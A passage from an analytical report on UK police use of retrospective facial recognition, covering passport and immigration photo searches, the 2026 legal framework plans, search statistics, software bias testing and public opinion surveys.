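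JUSTICE, a law reform charity, said that access to passport, immigration and driving licence photos should be exceptional, a last resort and subject to independent authorisation. The current policy already makes a search close to a last resort, so JUSTICE's main addition would be independent authorisation. Its proposal could still allow a search in the murder case but would rule out Philp's routine searches.

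The campaign group Big Brother Watch welcomed the consultation as urgent in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), and complained that facial recognition had spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. Digital rights groups followed in June 2026 with a joint letter to the Home Office setting out what they considered the minimum human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

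In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, recommended putting the general rules and key safeguards in an Act of Parliament and the details in secondary legislation, arguing that this would keep the law agile. But ministers can usually change secondary legislation with much less scrutiny than an Act receives. If the list of crimes that justify a passport search were in secondary legislation, a later minister could lengthen it fairly easily.

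Police figures mostly stressed consistency. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, welcomed a clearer framework that would help forces adopt the technology "consistently, responsibly" and with public confidence. His comment, which the government published with its plans in November, did not address passport photos.

### The November 2026 plans

The government published its response on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it promised a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for the organisations that use these technologies. The consultation had proposed a framework for law enforcement only, but it will now also cover other public bodies. This could matter for passport searches, because a law that applied only to police forces might not cover the Home Office staff who run the searches.

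The EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office's consultation on facial recognition received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, and that the Home Office did not treat them as representative of public opinion. That was sensible, since people who answer such a consultation tend to have strong views.

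The planned watchdog would have much more power than Sampson had. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it would monitor compliance, advise on standards and, in extreme cases, take enforcement action that could lead a court to ban a force from using the technology. The government would also consult it when writing a statutory code of practice. However, a court ban would come after something had gone wrong, and the announcement does not mention independent approval of individual searches.

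The announcement also does not mention passport or immigration photos. Its main new restriction is that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That is sensible for live cameras but makes no sense for a database, which has no location. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the same day, as an example of proportionality, that she would not expect police to use live cameras over an unpaid parking fine. Few people would disagree, but the example does not show whether using facial recognition for shoplifting is proportionate.

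Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked in February for a regulatory regime that put principles such as necessity into practice (*Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, 2026). On 17 November he welcomed the government's plans as an important step and was pleased that the watchdog would have compliance powers. But *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also lists seven questions on which he thought the plans lacked detail. He asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like, which safeguards would go in the Act rather than the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

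Passport searches depend on the answer to his question about proportionality. A law could require every search to be proportionate and still leave the Home Office to decide whether a search over a theft is proportionate, which is roughly what Philp and Sampson first disagreed about.

The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, Jones confirmed in a written answer on 21 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament). The bill had not reached Parliament when Webster made his statement. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee is examining what governance would keep the technology's use proportionate and maintain public confidence, and is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027.

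## How far the searches spread and what the public accepts

Police now search their own photos more than ten times as often as they did in 2021. Passport searches have also increased, but only to a few hundred a year. The routine searching that Sampson warned about has so far happened only in the police database. His argument about trust is stronger, because the public and even the data protection regulator learned late about both the passport searches and a bias in the police software.

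### Searches of police photos

The number of searches was rising steeply before Philp set his target. In *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, Wilding and Milmo used Home Office data to count just over 85,000 PND searches in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2021. The increase was apparently due partly to new algorithms, introduced from November 2021, that made the database easier to search. The first four months of 2023 put that year on course to exceed 130,000 searches.

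Philp asked for more than 200,000 searches. Police ran over 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, which relies on figures that The Telegraph and Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. The latest total is 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software. The post attributes the count to an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

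| Period | Searches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | fewer than about 28,500 | implied by the increase in 2022 |
| 2022 | just over 85,000 | Home Office data |
| 2023 | over 130,000 | projected from January to April |
| 2024 | over 250,000 | freedom of information figures |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 291,341 | inspectorate, as CaraComp reports it |

Forces clearly passed 200,000 searches, but none of these totals covers the year to May 2024, Philp's deadline, so it is uncertain whether they met it. The 2024 figure may also include searches of forces' own local photos, which did not count towards the target. Philp had singled out Essex for running the most PND searches per officer, yet Essex Police later said it had no accurate monthly figures for January to April 2024 because its processes had changed.

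It is also unclear how much of the increase Philp caused. The 2023 projection was already 52% above the 2022 total, but the jump to 250,000 was steeper, so his letter may have helped. Most of the later growth came from outside London, since the Metropolitan Police's searches rose only from 24,677 in 2022 to about 30,000 in 2024. That fits Philp's complaint that some forces were doing far less than they could.

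The pressure continued after he left office. Biometric Update reports that in 2025 the inspectorate told forces to adopt, by June, a rule requiring them to search the PND "and other relevant databases" before closing an investigation.

### What the police use them for

Police introduced retrospective facial recognition searches to catch serious and violent offenders but now use them mostly in low-level investigations, according to a Telegraph finding reported by Cutler (2025) in *Police forces urged to 'fully exploit' facial recognition*. Biometric Update gives mail theft and antisocial behaviour as examples. Philp had openly asked for searches across the whole range of crimes, so what looks like mission creep was at least partly the intended result of policy.

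Essex Police used the technology in 16 investigations that it later classed as "non-crime". Philp called reports of misuse "deeply concerning" and said police should never use the technology for such investigations. But an officer may not know at the start whether a crime has happened, so these 16 cases are weak evidence of misuse.

The reported use of searches to identify witnesses and victims is a clearer extension. Cutler writes that officers are encouraged to obtain pictures of witnesses and victims as well as suspects. In *Minister Philp to Jess Phillips MP Criminal Justice Bill*, Philp was already answering a question from Phillips, a Labour MP, about using the technology to find potential witnesses. A search of custody images can identify a witness only if the police have arrested that person before. Passport photos would remove this limit, which gives investigators a reason to want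 them even when looking for someone who has done nothing wrong.

Sampson warned in 2025 that "unlimited expansion" could lead police to monitor protests and industrial disputes where nobody had committed a crime. The Home Office reports that police used retrospective searches to identify 127 suspects after the August 2024 riots. Those people were suspected of serious disorder, so the searches were not the kind of monitoring he warned about.

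More searches do not necessarily solve more crimes. The inspectors found that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp, but a possible match can be the wrong person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that Police Scotland got 57 leads from 3,813 PND searches in 2023–24, a rate of about 1.5%. Scotland may do worse than other places because many of its custody images are low quality. Still, the review concluded that the technology had limited effectiveness overall, though it could be very valuable in some serious cases.

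The Metropolitan Police could not tell Wilding and Milmo how many arrests its searches had produced. Good individual cases support Philp's position, including that of a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a retrospective search identified him. A South Wales Police study, which the Home Office cited in October 2023, found that identifications typically took minutes with the technology and around fourteen days without it. The study supports Philp's claim about saving time in cases where a search succeeds, but it does not show how often that happens.

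The Scottish review also called retrospective searches of police photos "both lawful and ethical". The office that wrote it had called Philp's passport plan egregious. Like Sampson, it objected to the choice of database.

### Passport and immigration searches

In January 2024, three months after Philp announced his passport plan, Liberty Investigates disclosed that police were already using searches of passport photos. Home Office data it obtained through a freedom of information request showed 391 searches in five years, more than 300 of them in the first nine months of 2023, before Philp's speech. Over two-thirds of the territorial forces in England, Wales and Scotland had requested at least one search that year, and the Metropolitan Police accounted for almost a third of the total. Police had also obtained 11 searches of the immigration database.

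Privacy International published a second set of figures in 2025. The passport numbers came from Big Brother Watch's freedom of information requests and covered 31 forces, while the immigration numbers came from the Home Office.

| Period | Passport searches (31 forces) | Immigration searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | not given |
| 2023 | 417 | 16 |
| 2024 | 377, January to October | 102 |
| 2025 | not given | 34, January to mid-May |

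The two disclosures are compatible, although 417 searches in one year is more than the 391 that Liberty Investigates reported for five. The earlier count appears to stop in September 2023, and more than 300 searches in nine months is a rate of at least 400 a year, close to the later figure. But the two counts can't reliably be added together, because one came from the department that ran the searches and the other from the forces that requested them, which may record a request differently or lose track of it.

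Campaigners said that the searches had "skyrocketed", and they did rise steeply between 2020 and 2023, from almost nothing. Growth in passport searches then largely stopped. The 2024 figure works out at about 450 a year, 8% more than in 2023. Immigration searches rose more than sixfold in 2024, but the rate was slightly lower in early 2025. If police had started using passport photos for ordinary shoplifting after Philp's speech, the totals should have been far higher.

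The published figures show that passport searches were rare, which is consistent with the Home Office's account that it allows them only for the most serious offences. The department has denied running them for shoplifting. The Metropolitan Police said that its retrospective searches had helped in investigations of murder, rape and assault, though "assault" can mean anything from a push to a stabbing. None of the published counts breaks the passport searches down by offence, so the only evidence that all of them were for serious crimes is the Home Office's own account.

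Even a few hundred searches involve many people, because each may compare a face with about 58 million passport photos. At that rate, 417 searches could mean about 24 billion comparisons, and people see almost none of them.

The secrecy is harder to defend, because the Information Commissioner's Office, which has formal power over these photos, seems to have learned of the searches from journalists. After Liberty Investigates told the regulator about them, a spokesman said it was now raising the passport database with the Home Office "in light of this additional information". David Davis said ministers should at least tell the Commons who had authorised the searches. When the later figures came out, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti compared faith in the software with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent postmasters.

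Ministers' answers to Parliament did not clear this up. One minister told the Lords that police were not searching photos from the EU Settled Status scheme to identify suspects, according to Parallel Parliament. Privacy International says the immigration database being searched for police includes photos from that scheme. Both statements could be true if the searches excluded those photos, but the public had no way to find out.

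### The one-button platform and driving licences

Philp's one-button platform was due by October 2025. In March 2025, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner still described the new national facial matching service as a Home Office project that had yet to deliver its software and move data. Under Home Office guidance issued in April 2026, police still had to email Home Office staff to request each passport search, so officers did not have a one-button search for passport photos.

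The project's delay has been an unintended safeguard, because an officer who has to fill in a form and wait for two other people to look at the result will not do it for a minor theft. A platform that removed this effort would probably increase searches even if the written criteria stayed the same, so the low totals so far are a poor guide to how many there would be once it arrived. The government wants the technology used more in general. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that in January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced substantial investment in facial recognition and a new National Police Service.

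The plan to add about 50 million driving licence holders' photos to police searches also stalled, because the Criminal Justice Bill, which contained the power, fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Police have continued to press for access, according to Biometric Update.

### Bias in the police software

Philp's assurance about bias concerned live systems. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and found no statistically significant difference by age, sex or ethnicity at the settings police used. The Police National Database runs on different software, made by Cognitec. According to the Home Office, the government commissioned a test of that software only in winter 2023, as part of the drive for more searches. Philp was therefore asking forces to double their use of the software before the Laboratory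 had tested it for bias.

The Laboratory searched for people whose photos were in a test database and for people whose photos were not. Any candidate returned for someone in the second group is false. At the lower threshold of 0.80, the software returned false candidates in 0.04% of searches for white people in the second group, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rates would probably be higher on the PND, since a larger database yields more false candidates.

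The Home Office says in its summary that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups. This wording understates a difference of more than a hundredfold.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false candidates in the test, but also removed some true matches. The Home Office says at the setting police use, the software finds over 99% of the people on file, so police seem to have been working at or near the lower threshold. The department did not mention raising it in the response it published in December 2025. Police chiefs updated their equality assessments, forces reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm.

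The Laboratory has tested the replacement and found that police can run it at settings with no statistically significant bias. Operational testing was due to begin in early 2026, but the Home Office gave no date for the changeover. According to a November 2026 post by CaraComp, the inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests police were still using the old software when they inspected.

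Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said in January 2026 that the National Physical Laboratory had shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. (Another minister gave the same month for the signing of the test contracts, in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), so one of the dates may be imprecise.) The results did not come out until December 2025, about 21 months later, and police ran hundreds of thousands of searches in between. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, which she found disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

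### Whether the human checks work

Police argue that the bias does little harm because a trained operator and an investigating officer both look at every match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a case in which these checks did not help. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a search flagged him as a possible suspect. The force later told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. If they had, the human check failed too. Checking matches is difficult because the software picks out the faces most like the suspect's, so even the wrong candidates look similar.

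One arrest cannot show how often this happens, but the inspectors' findings are broader. CaraComp reports that they found some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without doing enough other checks, and that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, a wrongly suspected person would struggle to find out why the police came, and a force could not count its mistakes.

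The data protection regulator, the ICO, found similar weaknesses when it audited five forces. Compliance was lower for retrospective than for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Perhaps forces take more care with live cameras because they attract most of the controversy. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias in their training data and watchlists.

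These problems concern searches of police photos. The Laboratory's results do not tell us how accurate passport searches are.

### What the public accepts

Most people seem to accept retrospective facial recognition. The government surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, according to the Home Office. Of them, 81% said retrospective use was always or usually acceptable. This is good evidence for Philp's general view that the public wants police to use the technology.

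Approval of retrospective searches is weaker evidence about passports, because someone can approve of them while thinking only of photos of people the police have arrested. In the Information Commissioner's survey, which asked specifically about passport and immigration photos, between 67% and 72% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching them. This clear majority counts against the idea that the public finds such searches intolerable in themselves. Sampson's critics could reasonably say that he overestimated how much people would mind.

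But he was warning about routine searches for every suspected crime, and people who are comfortable with a passport search for a murderer may feel differently about one for a shoplifter. An answer of "somewhat comfortable" does not show which crimes they would accept a search for. A single survey also cannot show whether trust has fallen. Researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after people learned of the searches, ideally comparing those who had heard of them with those who had not.

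National averages can also hide the views of the people with most reason to worry. If the software wrongly picks out Black women far more often than white people, their trust matters more to Sampson's argument than their share of a national sample would suggest. The government held a public dialogue with under-represented groups, published as *Police use of facial recognition technology*. A dialogue can explore what people fear and which safeguards would reassure them, but it cannot measure how many others agree. The government concluded from its consultation and engagement as a whole that the public supports a specific law but disagrees on what it should contain. Someone can be comfortable with the searches and still want Parliament to limit them, which is fairly close to Sampson's own position.

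Complaints are also a poor guide to what the public accepts. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that neither Police Scotland nor the commissioner's office had received any about retrospective searches between April 2023 and January 2025. People may have been content, but they may not have known about the searches, which leave no trace that the person in the photo can see. Even some forces were confused about their own use of the technology. In 2023, 13 of the UK's 45 territorial forces denied having used retrospective facial recognition in 2022, although Home Office figures showed that they had run thousands of searches between them. Humberside Police explained that it had mistaken the question for one about live cameras.
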